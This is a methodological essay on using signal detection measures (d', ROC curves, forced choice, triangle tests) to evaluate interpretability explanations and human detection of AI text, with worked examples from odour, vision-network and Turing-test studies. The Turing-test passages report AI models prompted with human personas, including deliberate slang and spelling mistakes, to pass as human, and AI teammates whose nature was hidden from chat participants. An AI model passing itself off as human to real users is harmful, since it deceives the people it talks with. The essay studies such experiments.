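A hit rate and a false alarm rate give one point on an ROC curve. Landy lists ways to get more points: telling judges to be stricter or more lenient, changing the share of matching items, or changing the rewards for each kind of answer. But each new criterion requires another block of trials.

Asking judges how sure they are is quicker. Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe a scale on which the judge answers yes or no and adds "sure", "maybe" or "guessing", which makes six possible answers. Four will do if judges can't cope with six, but fewer than four don't give enough points to show the shape of the curve.

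To get the points, the researcher first counts only the surest yes as a yes, then the top two answers, and so on down the scale. The manual by Christensen and Brockhoff includes a set of odour judgments with 375 trials for each of two kinds of item. On the items where yes was correct, the six answers from surest yes to surest no occurred 112, 112, 72, 53, 22 and 4 times. On the other items, they occurred 7, 38, 50, 117, 101 and 62 times. Taking running totals from the surest yes and dividing each by 375 gives the following rates.

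| Answers counted as yes | Hit rate | False alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.299 | 0.019 | −0.53 | −2.08 | 1.55 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.25 | −1.18 | 1.42 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.789 | 0.253 | 0.80 | −0.66 | 1.47 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.931 | 0.565 | 1.48 | 0.16 | 1.32 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.989 | 0.835 | 2.30 | 0.97 | 1.33 |

Counting all six answers as yes makes the hit rate and the false alarm rate both 1, so six answers give five useful points. Plotting the hit rates against the false alarm rates gives the ROC curve. A judge with no sensitivity would produce points along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, and the curve bends further towards the top left as sensitivity increases.

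The curve can also test the idea that judges either know the answer or guess. Landy shows that a simple model of this idea predicts two straight lines that meet at a corner, while signal detection theory predicts a smooth curve.

### What the slope shows

The values of d′ in the table drift down from 1.55 to 1.33. If the two bell curves had the same width, d′ would be the same in every row, apart from chance variation. To check this, the researcher plots z(H) against z(F). The points fall on a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the impressions from non-matching items divided by that from matching ones. If the widths are equal, the slope is 1 and the line crosses the vertical axis at d′.

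Suppose the impressions from matching items vary three times as much as those from the other items. A criterion shift of one standard deviation on the narrow curve is then a third of a standard deviation on the wide one, so the slope is 1/3. For the odour judgments the slope is about 0.92, so the matching items' impressions varied about 8% more.

An ordinary regression line is good enough for a rough estimate of the slope, but it assumes that the horizontal-axis values contain no error. Here both rates are estimated from the judge's answers, so both contain error. Landy recommends maximum likelihood, which finds the curve that makes the observed ratings most probable. One way to fit it is an ordinal probit regression in which the kind of item affects both the average and the spread of the impressions.

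With s for the slope, the measure of sensitivity that allows for unequal widths is

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

For the odour judgments, the fitted line gives a d_a of 1.43. Judges A (90% hits and 50% false alarms) and B (70% hits and 30% false alarms) have different d′ values. If their answers lie on a single line, that line has a slope of 1.44 and both judges have a d_a of 1.03.

Anyone who copies the formula should check how the source defines s. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which applies the method to language models, defines s as above but multiplies z(H) by it instead of z(F). That version is correct only if s is the inverse ratio. With the definition given, it produces 1.49 for judge A and 1.03 for judge B, even though they lie on the same curve.

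### Area under the curve and A′

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen matching item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-matching one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a judge with no sensitivity and 1 for a perfect judge. It also equals the share of 2-AFC trials the same judge should get right if they favour neither position. For the odour data, the area is 0.83 under straight lines joining the points and 0.84 under the smooth curve, which lies slightly above those lines.

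Wichchukit and O'Mahony recommend the area under the ROC curve (AUC) when the curve is lopsided, because the area doesn't depend on the shape of the underlying distributions. Multiplying z(AUC) by √2 converts it to the scale of d′. *Represented but misread* makes this conversion for language models that classify texts as human or AI-written, using the strength of the model's preference for one answer in place of a confidence rating. A model that gives nearly every text the same label may still prefer that label more strongly when it is correct. The area reflects this difference, which the final answers alone would not show.

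Without ratings, some researchers estimate the area from a single pair of rates. If H is at least as large as F, the index is

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

Judge A has an A′ of 0.81 and judge B has 0.79. A′ doesn't need the correction for a false alarm rate of zero, so the cautious judge with 70% hits and no false alarms gets 0.925. But infinitely many ROC curves pass through a single point, and the area A′ gives depends on an unstated assumption about the curve's shape. Using A′ therefore doesn't prevent the false differences between conditions that Levi and colleagues found in their simulations. There is little reason to use it when a study can collect confidence ratings.

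*Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* proposes applying A′ to the explanations that recommender systems give when they suggest films or products. An explanation such as "this film has a director you like" contains two claims. *Fidelity* concerns the claim about the film, and *attunement* concerns the claim about the user's taste. For fidelity, an explanation scores a hit if it says a film has a feature and the film does have it, a false alarm if the film lacks it, and a miss if it denies a feature the film has. Attunement is scored the same way, and a feature counts as one the user likes if it belongs to a film the user rated three stars or higher.

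The two outcomes combine into a score called *veracity*. When there are both right and wrong claims, the restrictive rule gives priority to the wrong one and the permissive rule to the right one. The test used 30 film-feature pairs for each of four kinds of explanation.

| Kind of explanation | A′, restrictive | A′, permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| True of the film, random for the user | 0.88 | 0.92 |
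| Right for the user, random for the film | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Chosen to be both | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The proposal favours the restrictive rule because it separates half-right explanations from good ones more clearly. That seems reasonable, although 30 pairs are not many for differences of this size. The larger limitation is that no one had to read the explanations. A high score means the claims are true of the film and the user, but a reader could still fail to understand them, and the system could have recommended the film for other reasons.

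### "Not sure" answers

Wichchukit and O'Mahony don't allow "don't know" as an answer, but Landy's example of a five-point scale has a middle option for people who have no idea. The middle option is harmless on a rating scale, because the researcher counts it as a yes for some points on the curve and as a no for others. It causes trouble when a study offers yes, no and "not sure" and calculates a single d′.

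In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into groups of three for a ten-minute text chat about a shared task. Some of the teammates were AI agents, which the participants learned only at the end. After the chat, each participant labelled both teammates as human, AI or "not sure". Of the 685 judgments of AI teammates, 217 were "AI", 358 were "human" and 110 were "not sure". Of the 887 judgments of human teammates, 245 were "AI", 495 were "human" and 147 were "not sure".

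Yan and colleagues report a d′ of 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257. They divided the number of "AI" answers by all judgments, including the unsure ones. This has the same effect as counting "not sure" as "human", although they write that they did not force the unsure answers into either category. The table compares this method with the alternatives, using the same correction throughout.

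| Treatment of "not sure" | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as "human" | 0.317 | 0.276 | 0.117 | 0.53 |
| Left out | 0.378 | 0.331 | 0.125 | 0.37 |
| Counted as "AI" | 0.477 | 0.442 | 0.089 | 0.10 |

How one interprets "not sure" hardly affects d′ here, because people could barely tell the two kinds of teammate apart and were about equally unsure of both (16% and 17%). But the criterion, which measures how reluctant people were to call a teammate an AI, depends mostly on that interpretation.

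When judges have some sensitivity, leaving out the "not sure" answers can inflate d′ badly. Suppose an unbiased judge has a d′ of 1 and says "not sure" whenever the impression falls within half a standard deviation of the midpoint. This removes about a third of the trials. Among the rest, the hit rate is 76% and the false alarm rate 24%, so d′ appears to be 1.41 because the hard cases are gone. An explanation that makes people more willing to say "not sure" can seem to improve their understanding for this reason alone. It is safer to make judges choose and let them mark the choice as a guess.

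A graded rating can detect a small difference that a choice between labels misses. The chat data suggest that people may have had a little sensitivity after all. Before labelling their teammates, participants rated how human each one seemed, and the AI agents averaged 5.10 against 5.40 for people (p < 0.001). If the ratings are treated as independent, the test statistic implies a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, which is small but well inside the confidence interval for d′.

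Yan and colleagues also calculated d′ for each participant and concluded from the low values that everyone was about equally poor at the task, but two judgments per person are too few to show this. A participant with one human and one AI teammate gets a corrected d′ of 1.35 for labeling both correctly, 0 for giving both the same label, and −1.35 for labeling both wrongly. Someone very good at recognizing AI would therefore get the same score as someone who guessed both correctly.

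A statistical model based on features such as word choice and tone picked out the AI in 95% of the groups with two people and one agent, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. The chats therefore contained usable clues, and the low d′ reflects how people interpreted the conversations.

### Two rules for same–different judgments

In a same–different trial, a hit is the answer "different" to a pair that differs, for instance because only one of the texts activates the feature, and a false alarm is the answer "different" to a pair whose texts are of the same kind. Francis and Irwin (1995), in *Decision strategies and visual-field asymmetries in same-different judgments of word meaning*, warn against putting these rates into the yes–no formula for d′, because the judge has two impressions to combine and can do so in more than one way.

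With the *β rule*, the judge classifies each item separately and says "different" if the labels don't match. With the *τ rule*, the judge ignores the labels and says "different" if the two impressions are further apart than some threshold.

Francis and Irwin illustrate this with two varieties of apple that a judge can tell apart only by weight. One averages 90 grams and the other 100, each with a standard deviation of 10, so d′ is 1. A judge who uses the β rule with a cutoff of 90 grams will call apples of 100 and 130 grams the same variety, because both are above the cutoff. A judge who uses the τ rule with a threshold of 20 grams will call them different. If the apples weigh 80 and 110 grams, both judges will call them different.

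The formulas differ accordingly. For a judge who uses the β rule with the cutoff halfway between the two kinds, let p = Φ(d′/2), the probability of classifying a single item correctly. The judge gets a pair right by classifying both items correctly or both wrongly, so with equal numbers of same and different pairs

p(correct) = p² + (1 − p)²

For the τ rule, the difference between two impressions has a standard deviation of √2. Its average is 0 for a pair of the same kind and d′ in one direction or the other for a different pair. Therefore

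F = 2Φ(−τ/√2)

H = Φ((d′ − τ)/√2) + Φ((−d′ − τ)/√2)

The researcher finds τ from the false alarm rate, then tries values of d′ until the predicted hit rate matches the observed one. In a small example from Christensen and Brockhoff's manual, a judge compared 13 different pairs and 13 same pairs, and said "different" to 9 of the different pairs and 5 of the same pairs.

| Assumption | d′ |
|---|---|
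| τ rule | 1.9 |
| β rule, cutoff halfway | 1.5 |
| Yes–no formula (wrong for this format) | 0.8 |

All three figures come from the same 26 answers, so readers need to know which decision rule a study assumed when it calculated d′ from same–different trials.

### Finding out which rule judges use

Confidence ratings also help show whether a judge is using the β rule or the τ rule. The β rule produces an ROC curve that is symmetrical about the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right, while the τ rule produces a lopsided one. The researcher fits both theoretical curves to the ratings and sees which fits better. According to Wichchukit and O'Mahony, this works best when d′ is between about 1.8 and 2.5, because the shapes are hard to tell apart outside that range.

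In tasting experiments, the τ rule usually fits better. Wichchukit and O'Mahony review studies of orange drinks, raspberry drinks and milk that support this. In another study, four judges compared weak salt solutions with pure water in more than 2,000 trials, and all used the τ rule. But in a different experiment, where judges classified each sample as salt or water before comparing the pair, two of four switched to the β rule.

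Francis and Irwin tested word meanings in two experiments. They briefly showed people two words, each naming something natural, like "whale", or artificial, like "gun". People rated on a six-point scale how confident they were that the words belonged to the same category. Here, by contrast, the β rule fitted better in both experiments, as one would expect if people already have the categories in mind. But in the first experiment, people also had to classify one of the words before comparing it with the other, which may have encouraged them to use labels.

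A judge who has just read an explanation probably judges more like the readers than the tasters, because the explanation supplies a category to sort the texts into. A judge without an explanation has no such category and may well judge by how different the texts seem. Giving judges an explanation could therefore change their decision rule as well as their sensitivity, and a researcher who used one formula for both conditions would then miscalculate the difference in sensitivity.

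The shape of the curve can mislead. Hautus, O'Mahony and Lee (2008), in *Decision strategies determined from the shape of the same-different roc curve*, note that earlier studies made the standard assumptions without asking how violating them would affect the conclusion. One assumption that may fail in practice is that the judge's impressions of the two texts are independent. Dai, Versfeld and Green show that the β rule is best when the impressions are independent, while the τ rule is best when they are highly correlated. If a judge's mood makes both texts in a pair seem to fit better than usual, comparing them cancels the shared error, whereas classifying them separately leaves it in.

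*An area theorem for the same-different experiment* proves that, if the τ rule fits, the area under the curve equals the highest share of correct answers that an unbiased judge could achieve with the β rule.

 

To see why, let x be the difference between the impressions in a random same pair, and y the difference in a random different pair. The area is the probability that y is larger than x in absolute value, which happens exactly when y − x and y + x have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of d′ (or −d′, if the different pair came in the other order). Each therefore has the same sign as its mean with probability p = Φ(d′/2), so their signs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the formula for the β rule. The result in *An area theorem for the same-different experiment* (1999) lets a researcher convert the area to d′ without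 estimating τ.

Same–different judgments are hard even for a judge who uses the best rule. At a d′ of 1, an unbiased judge gets 69% of yes–no trials right but only 57% of same–different trials, so researchers need more same–different judgments to detect the same sensitivity. Yes–no trials with confidence ratings are the better choice when judges have an explanation that names the property. Same–different trials are more useful when the question is whether people notice a difference that nobody has put into words.

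## Choosing which item fits the explanation

In a forced-choice task, the judge picks which of two or more items fits the explanation, and doesn't have to decide how close a fit is enough. Every trial has a correct answer, unlike one that asks which of two outputs people prefer.

### Picking the stronger impression

Suppose a judge has to choose between a contract clause that activates the "legal language" feature and a sentence about a lawyer's lunch that doesn't. In the signal detection model, the judge's impression of how well each text fits the explanation varies with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for the lunch sentence and d′ for the contract clause. The judge picks whichever text seems to fit better.

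The answer is correct when the clause's impression minus the sentence's impression is above zero. On average, this difference is d′. If the two impressions vary independently, their variances add up to 2, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2. Zero is therefore d′/√2 standard deviations below the average difference, and the share of the bell curve above zero is

p(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

A judge with a d′ of 1 is expected to get Φ(0.707), or 76%, right. If p is the proportion a judge gets right, d′ is √2 × z(p), so a judge who gets 80% right has a d′ of 1.19.

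The 76% is higher than the 69% for an unbiased judge in yes–no trials because each answer draws on two texts instead of one.

The main advantage over yes–no trials is that the judge needs no criterion, because leniency affects both texts equally. Someone who finds every text a bit legal has a stronger impression of both texts, but the difference between them stays the same.

The formula assumes that the judge's impressions of the two texts are independent, and it overestimates d′ if they are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the impressions has a standard deviation of 1 instead of √2. A judge with a true d′ of 1 would then score 84%, and the formula would convert that score to a d′ of 1.41.

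### Three or more options

With m options, the judge is right if the fitting item makes a stronger impression than all m − 1 others. Suppose its impression on one trial is z. Each of the other items has a probability of Φ(z) of making a weaker impression, so the probability that all of them do is Φ(z) multiplied by itself m − 1 times. Averaging over every value that z could take gives the formula in Christensen's guide:

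p(correct) = ∫ φ(z − d′) Φ(z)^(m−1) dz

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and the integral runs over all values of z. With two options, the result is Φ(d′/√2). With more than two, a computer has to evaluate the integral numerically.

| d′ | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 48.3% | 39.3% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 63.4% | 55.2% |
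| 1.5 | 85.6% | 76.6% | 70.2% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 86.6% | 82.3% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 96.9% | 95.6% |

A score of about 63% therefore means a d′ of 0.5 with two options but 1 with three.

Extra options make lucky guesses rarer but give the judge more to read. The formula also assumes that all the wrong options fit equally badly. If one of four texts is so absurd that nobody would pick it, the judge is choosing among only three. Someone with a d′ of 1 would then score 63%, which the four-option formula would convert to a d′ of about 1.3.

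### Favouring the left or the first

Forced choice is free of response bias only in Christensen's sense that favouring one answer leads to errors. A participant who tends to pick the item in one position therefore scores lower, which can be mistaken for poor understanding.

Suppose a judge with a d′ of 1 treats the text on the left as if it fitted one standard deviation better than it does. When the correct text is on the left, this bias adds to d′ and the judge picks correctly 92% of the time, since Φ(2/√2) is 0.92. When the correct text is on the right, the bias cancels d′ and the judge picks correctly half the time. The overall score is 71%, and the simple formula then gives a d′ of 0.79.

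The solution is to count "left" as a yes. Let H be the share of trials with the answer "left" when the correct text is on the left, and F the share with that answer when it is on the right. Then

d′ = [z(H) − z(F)] / √2

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For this judge, H is 0.92 and F is 0.50, so the formula gives the correct d′ of 1. The criterion is −0.71, and the negative sign means the judge favours the item on the left. The division by √2 is easy to forget, and omitting it makes d′ 41% too high.

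Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, measured position bias in a test of whether judges can recognize AI writing. The judges read a short story and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and were asked to identify either the AI's answer or the person's. Both answers were always correct, so judges couldn't find the AI by looking for mistakes. More than 3,800 people made one choice each, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 also served as judges. Zhao and colleagues report z(H) − z(F) as d′, so the table divides their d′ values by √2.

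| Judge | AI answers written by | d′ when asked for the AI's answer | d′ when asked for the person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.56 | −0.78 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1.48 | 1.42 |

GPT-4 strongly favoured the first answer. When it had to find the AI's answer, it chose the first one about three quarters of the time (a criterion of −0.715). People judging GPT-4's answers showed no preference for either position on average, but this could be because some favoured the first answer and others the second. Each person made only one choice, so the experiment can't show how tiredness affects judges.

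The wording of the question also made a difference. People did better when asked to pick the AI's answer than when asked to pick the person's, although both questions involve the same comparison and should give the same d′. When asked to pick the person's answer, GPT-4 did worse than guessing because it took longer answers to be human, and the longer answers were usually GPT-4's. A study of explanations should therefore not ask some judges which text activates the feature and others which one doesn't, unless it intends to compare the results.

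Researchers can show each pair in both orders to equal numbers of judges, as Zhao and colleagues did. For each judge, the correct item should also appear on each side equally often, in an unpredictable sequence. These steps keep a preference for one side from helping one explanation more than another, but the preference still lowers accuracy, so the researcher still has to use the formula with H and F.

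The half-trial correction also limits how high d′ can go when there are only a few trials per position. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ for each pair of answers from four judgments in each order, so no pair could score above 1.81 on the table's scale. GPT-5 was probably better at the task than its figures suggest.

### Predicting what a unit responds to

The best-known forced-choice experiments on explanations are about image recognition. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers in Tübingen tested whether people could predict the behaviour of single *units*, the small parts of a network that each respond to some pattern in an image. A popular way to explain a unit is to start with random noise and adjust the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. These synthetic images are often striking, but it was unclear whether they taught people anything.

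*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared synthetic feature visualizations of a network unit with ordinary photographs that activate the unit strongly. Participants studied these reference images, then chose which of two new photographs also activated the unit strongly. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images (d′ = 1.29) and 92% with photographs (d′ = 1.99), which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without reference images, accuracy was close to 50%.

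People who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. The number of examples affected scores more. With a single reference image, participants scored 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. The first experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 found the same advantage for photographs.

Dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so photographs of dogs can't show which of the two a unit responds to. This task doesn't reveal that weakness. Synthetic images are supposed to isolate the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They showed people two copies of the same photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part, and asked them to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The experiment had over 12,000 trials, of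 which 7,350 remained after quality checks.

People were right 60% of the time without reference images and 66 to 68% of the time with any kind of reference image, and d′ rose from 0.36 to about 0.6. Synthetic images had no clear advantage over photographs. People who saw no reference images may have assumed that the unit responded to the main object in the photograph and picked the copy that left it visible. A study needs a group that sees no explanation because comparing only with the 50% guessing level would suggest that the reference images added 16 to 18 points, rather than 6 to 8.

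*Sparks of Explainability* later used the same task to compare newer synthetic images. It found no significant difference between showing people the older synthetic images and showing them no reference images. The units of a vision transformer, a more recent kind of network, were harder to predict than those of two older networks.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), the largest of the Tübingen studies, tested whether bigger networks are easier to understand. It collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, which ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Neither larger networks nor more training data improved people's accuracy. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks,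 which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.19.

Only 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks. One check excluded anyone who chose the same position in more than 90% of trials. This catches people who click without looking, but not people with a milder preference for one position. Someone who picks the upper image 80% of the time passes this check, even though they can't score above 70% if the correct image is in each position equally often.

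Participants also rated their confidence. With photographs as references, confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks. With synthetic images, this was true of at most two networks, so participants had little idea when those images had helped them.

### Less extreme images

The 80% came from the easiest version of the task, in which one new photograph was among those that activated the unit most and the other was among those that activated it least. In a second experiment, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel kept the reference images but had participants choose between less extreme photographs, one from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activity and the other from the matching low percentile.

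Scores fell sharply even with photographs at the 99th percentile, which are still strong examples because only one in a hundred activates the unit more. With synthetic reference images, scores fell almost to 50%. Some units that people had predicted well in the easy version also became hard to predict, so the easy version doesn't reliably show which units people understand.

The harder version could be unfair. If a unit responded most strongly to dogs and slightly less to cars, reference images of dogs wouldn't help people choose between a car and a tree. Zimmermann and colleagues checked this and found that activity tapered off smoothly, without a separate cluster of strong responses. They concluded that the harder photographs probably reflect the same behaviour. But a smooth curve can also arise when several kinds of image activate the unit at overlapping strengths, so the check doesn't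 rule out the objection.

Either way, d′ depends as much on the items as on the judge. A d′ of 1.19 means that people could tell the most extreme photographs apart, and it can't be compared with a d′ from a study that used ordinary ones. Similarly, a high score on the texts that activate a feature most strongly may be a poor guide to how well people would judge the far more numerous texts that activate it less strongly.

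### Choosing by elimination

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* measured how well judges do in the Tübingen task by elimination alone. In a control experiment, it replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. It kept the weakly activating ones, so judges could still rule out whichever new photograph resembled them. Judges scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the network ViT-B/32.

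With the normal reference images, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* subtracts the control scores and concludes that the ranking reverses, because ViT-B/32 is further above its own baseline. The control experiment shows that the baselines differ, but the reversal depends on comparing the scores by subtraction. Dividing each improvement by the largest improvement possible, as the correction for guessing does, gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32. The safer conclusion is that these scores don't show which network is easier to understand.

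In an alternative task without wrong options, people see the reference images for a feature, then click where they expect it to be active in a new image. In a study of six vision transformers with 377 participants, a network trained conventionally on labelled images had a median score of 86. Four general-purpose "foundation" models of the same or similar size scored between 71 and 80. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score.

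The clicking task prevents people from answering by elimination, but it makes the score expected from guessing harder to determine. A click gets 50 points if the feature's activity at that spot equals its average over the image, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* calls this score chance. But random clicks average 50 only if half of the image is above the average and half below. If a feature is active only in a small area, so that 80% of the image is below the average, random clicks will average 35. Guessing therefore scores lower on features concentrated in a small area, which makes it more impressive that people located such features best.

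Experiments with people remain uncommon in this field. According to *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, researchers often evaluate the features of vision models with automatic measures alone, and those measures don't agree with one another.

### Turing tests with one partner or two

The apparent result of a Turing test can change a lot depending on whether judges do a yes–no task or a two-alternative forced choice (2-AFC) task. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a yes–no task, in which each judge chatted for five minutes with one partner, either a person or an AI, and then said which it was. Judges said GPT-4 was human in 54% of chats, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 22%, and real people in 67%.

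Judges who can't tell GPT-4 from a person would call both "human" equally often, so GPT-4's rate should be compared with the rate for people, not with 50%. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and people human 67% of the time. The difference was significant (p = 0.017) and gives a d′ of 0.34, which means judges could distinguish GPT-4 from people, but only slightly. Jones and Bergen compare with 50% instead, and say that GPT-4 passed because its 54% is not significantly different from 50%, while ELIZA's 22% is.

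In a later experiment, first released in 2025, Jones and Bergen had each judge chat with a person and an AI at the same time and then pick the human. In this two-alternative forced choice (2-AFC) design, a judge who can't tell them apart scores 50%, provided judges don't favor one side of the screen. The forced choice also removes the effect of general suspicion. Jones and Bergen think people call more humans AI as they come to expect better AI, but a judge who is equally suspicious of both partners still has to choose one.

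The table shows the results of both experiments. The results of the second come from UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. A *persona prompt* is an instruction to play a particular human character.

| Experiment | AI | Taken for the human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner | GPT-4, persona prompt | 54% | 0.34 |
| One partner | GPT-3.5, persona prompt | 50% | 0.44 |
| One partner | ELIZA | 22% | 1.21 |
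| Two partners | GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 73% | −0.87 |
| Two partners | LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 56% | −0.21 |
| Two partners | LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | 0.43 |
| Two partners | GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 0.51 |
| Two partners | ELIZA | 23% | 1.04 |
| Two partners | GPT-4o | 21% | 1.14 |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 has a clearly negative d′. Judges noticed a difference between it and real people, since they would otherwise have picked each about half the time, but they were usually wrong about which one was the human.

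The format, the model and the instructions all changed between the two experiments, so the difference between 54% and 73% doesn't by itself show that AI became much more humanlike. In the one-partner format, judges leaned towards saying "human", which raised GPT-4's figure. At a d′ of 0.34, judges choosing between two partners would have picked GPT-4 over the person only about 40% of the time.

The instructions mattered even more than the format. The prompt in the 2024 experiment told GPT-4 to be a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt because it did best in their earlier *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), where success varied substantially between prompts. In the two-partner experiment, the persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73%. GPT-4o was a baseline without the persona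 prompt, so its 21% is not evidence that it was worse than GPT-4 at imitating people.

ELIZA was the only system in both experiments, so it gives the clearest comparison between the formats. Its d′ was 1.21 with one partner and 1.04 with two, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Signal detection theory predicts a similar d′ in both formats, but one system isn't enough to confirm this.

The time limit may also matter. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticizes the five-minute limit and cites another two-partner experiment, with no time limit, in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. But that experiment used a different model, and UC San Diego reports that AI could still pass as human in a replication with 15-minute chats.

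People's ideas about how AI writes can also go out of date. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges learned or already knew to treat length as a clue. GPT-5's answers were no longer unusual in length, but judges still relied on length and made little use of better clues such as punctuation and typing errors. A statistical model using 12 features of the texts still distinguished GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy.

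## Picking the odd one out and sorting into groups

Unlike forced-choice trials, odd-one-out and sorting tasks don't specify which property matters, so the judge has to work out which items belong together. Food scientists use these tasks because tasters can often tell that two recipes differ without being able to say how.

In the triangle test, people pick the odd one out of three items. In the duo–trio test, they pick the item that matches a reference, and in the tetrad test, they sort four items into two pairs. Interpretability researchers mostly use larger versions of the triangle test, with four or five items that belong together and one that doesn't.

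### Three numbers on a line

Suppose a judge sees a contract clause that activates the "legal language" feature and two texts that don't: a recipe and the sentence about the lawyer's lunch. On a scale from 0 to 10 for legal language, the judge would rate the recipe 1, the lunch sentence 5 and the clause 7.

The same impressions of the texts can lead to a right or wrong answer, depending on the decision rule. A judge asked to pick the most legal text correctly chooses the clause, which scored 7. A judge asked to find the odd one out has to compare distances, and wrongly picks the recipe because it is 4 points from the nearest other text, while the lunch sentence and the clause are 2 points apart.

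Comparing distances is sometimes right when picking the strongest is wrong. If the clause had seemed like a 1 and the other two texts like a 6 and a 7, a judge comparing distances would have correctly picked the clause as the odd one out, while a judge picking the strongest would have chosen the wrong text. But this happens much less often than the reverse. At a d′ of 1, picking the strongest works in 63.4% of trials and comparing distances works in 41.8%. In 26.6% of all trials, picking the strongest is right and comparing distances is wrong, while the opposite happens in only 5.0%.

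To get the formula for the triangle test, start with the gap between the two items that are alike. The judge picks the third item if its distance from the midpoint of that pair is more than one and a half times the gap. Averaging over all possible gaps gives the formula in Christensen's guide, written here with a for d′√(2/3):

p(correct) = 2 ∫ φ(z) [Φ(a − z√3) + Φ(−a − z√3)] dz

The integral runs from zero to infinity, and z is the gap divided by √2. The first Φ covers the cases where the odd item lies on the expected side of the other two, and the second covers the cases where it lies on the wrong side but is still picked by luck. When d′ is 0, the formula gives 1/3.

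### The triangle puzzle

The triangle test and 3-AFC can use the same three items, and both have a guessing level of 1/3. But a judge with a d′ of 1 is expected to score 42% on the triangle test and 63% on 3-AFC. This difference puzzled food scientists until they had a model of the decision rules. The statistician Norman Gridgeman called it the paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators, in which people who had just picked the wrong sample as the odd one could still identify the strongest sample more often than chance.

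This is a paradox only if people either know the answer or guess. In that case, someone who fails the triangle test can't taste the difference and should get the next question right no more than 1/3 of the time. In the Thurstonian model, many of those failures come from trials like the one with the recipe, where the right item made the strongest impression but wasn't the most isolated. At a d′ of 1, judges who have just failed a triangle trial should still pick the strongest item correctly 46% of the time if their impressions haven't changed.

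The psychologist Jan Frijters worked out this explanation in "The Paradox of Discriminatory Nondiscriminators Resolved". He then tested it with smells in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics* (1980). Eighteen employees of a poultry research institute sniffed sets of three paper strips dipped in solutions of linalyl acetate, which smells of lavender. In separate sessions, they picked the odd strip, the strongest strip or the weakest strip.

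When one solution was about three times as concentrated as the other, people who were asked to pick the strongest strip were right 78% of the time, while two groups asked to pick the odd strip were right 59% and 56% of the time. Converted with the formula for each task, these scores give d′ values of 1.55, 1.94 and 1.75 respectively. On this measure, naming the property gave no advantage and, if anything, a disadvantage.

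Each of those scores comes from only 54 trials, so Frijters compared how steeply d′ rose with concentration over all six concentrations. A tenfold increase in concentration raised d′ by 3.90 when people looked for the odd strip and by 3.56 when they looked for the strongest or weakest. Frijters takes this as strong confirmation that d′ doesn't depend on the task. The difference is not significant, but given its standard error, the first figure could be anywhere from about 10% below the second to 29% above it. The experiment therefore shows that the model removes most of the discrepancy, but a moderate one could remain.

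Some trials used three identical strips, which reveal position bias because there is no right answer. People asked to pick the odd strip chose the first 47 times, the middle one 26 times and the last 35 times. Frijters's explanation is that the nose adapts to a smell, so each strip seems a little weaker than the one before. The middle strip then tends to seem intermediate in strength, and an intermediate item can never be the odd one. Something similar could happen with texts if judges become stricter or more lenient as they read. The odd item should therefore appear in each position equally often, as in forced choice.

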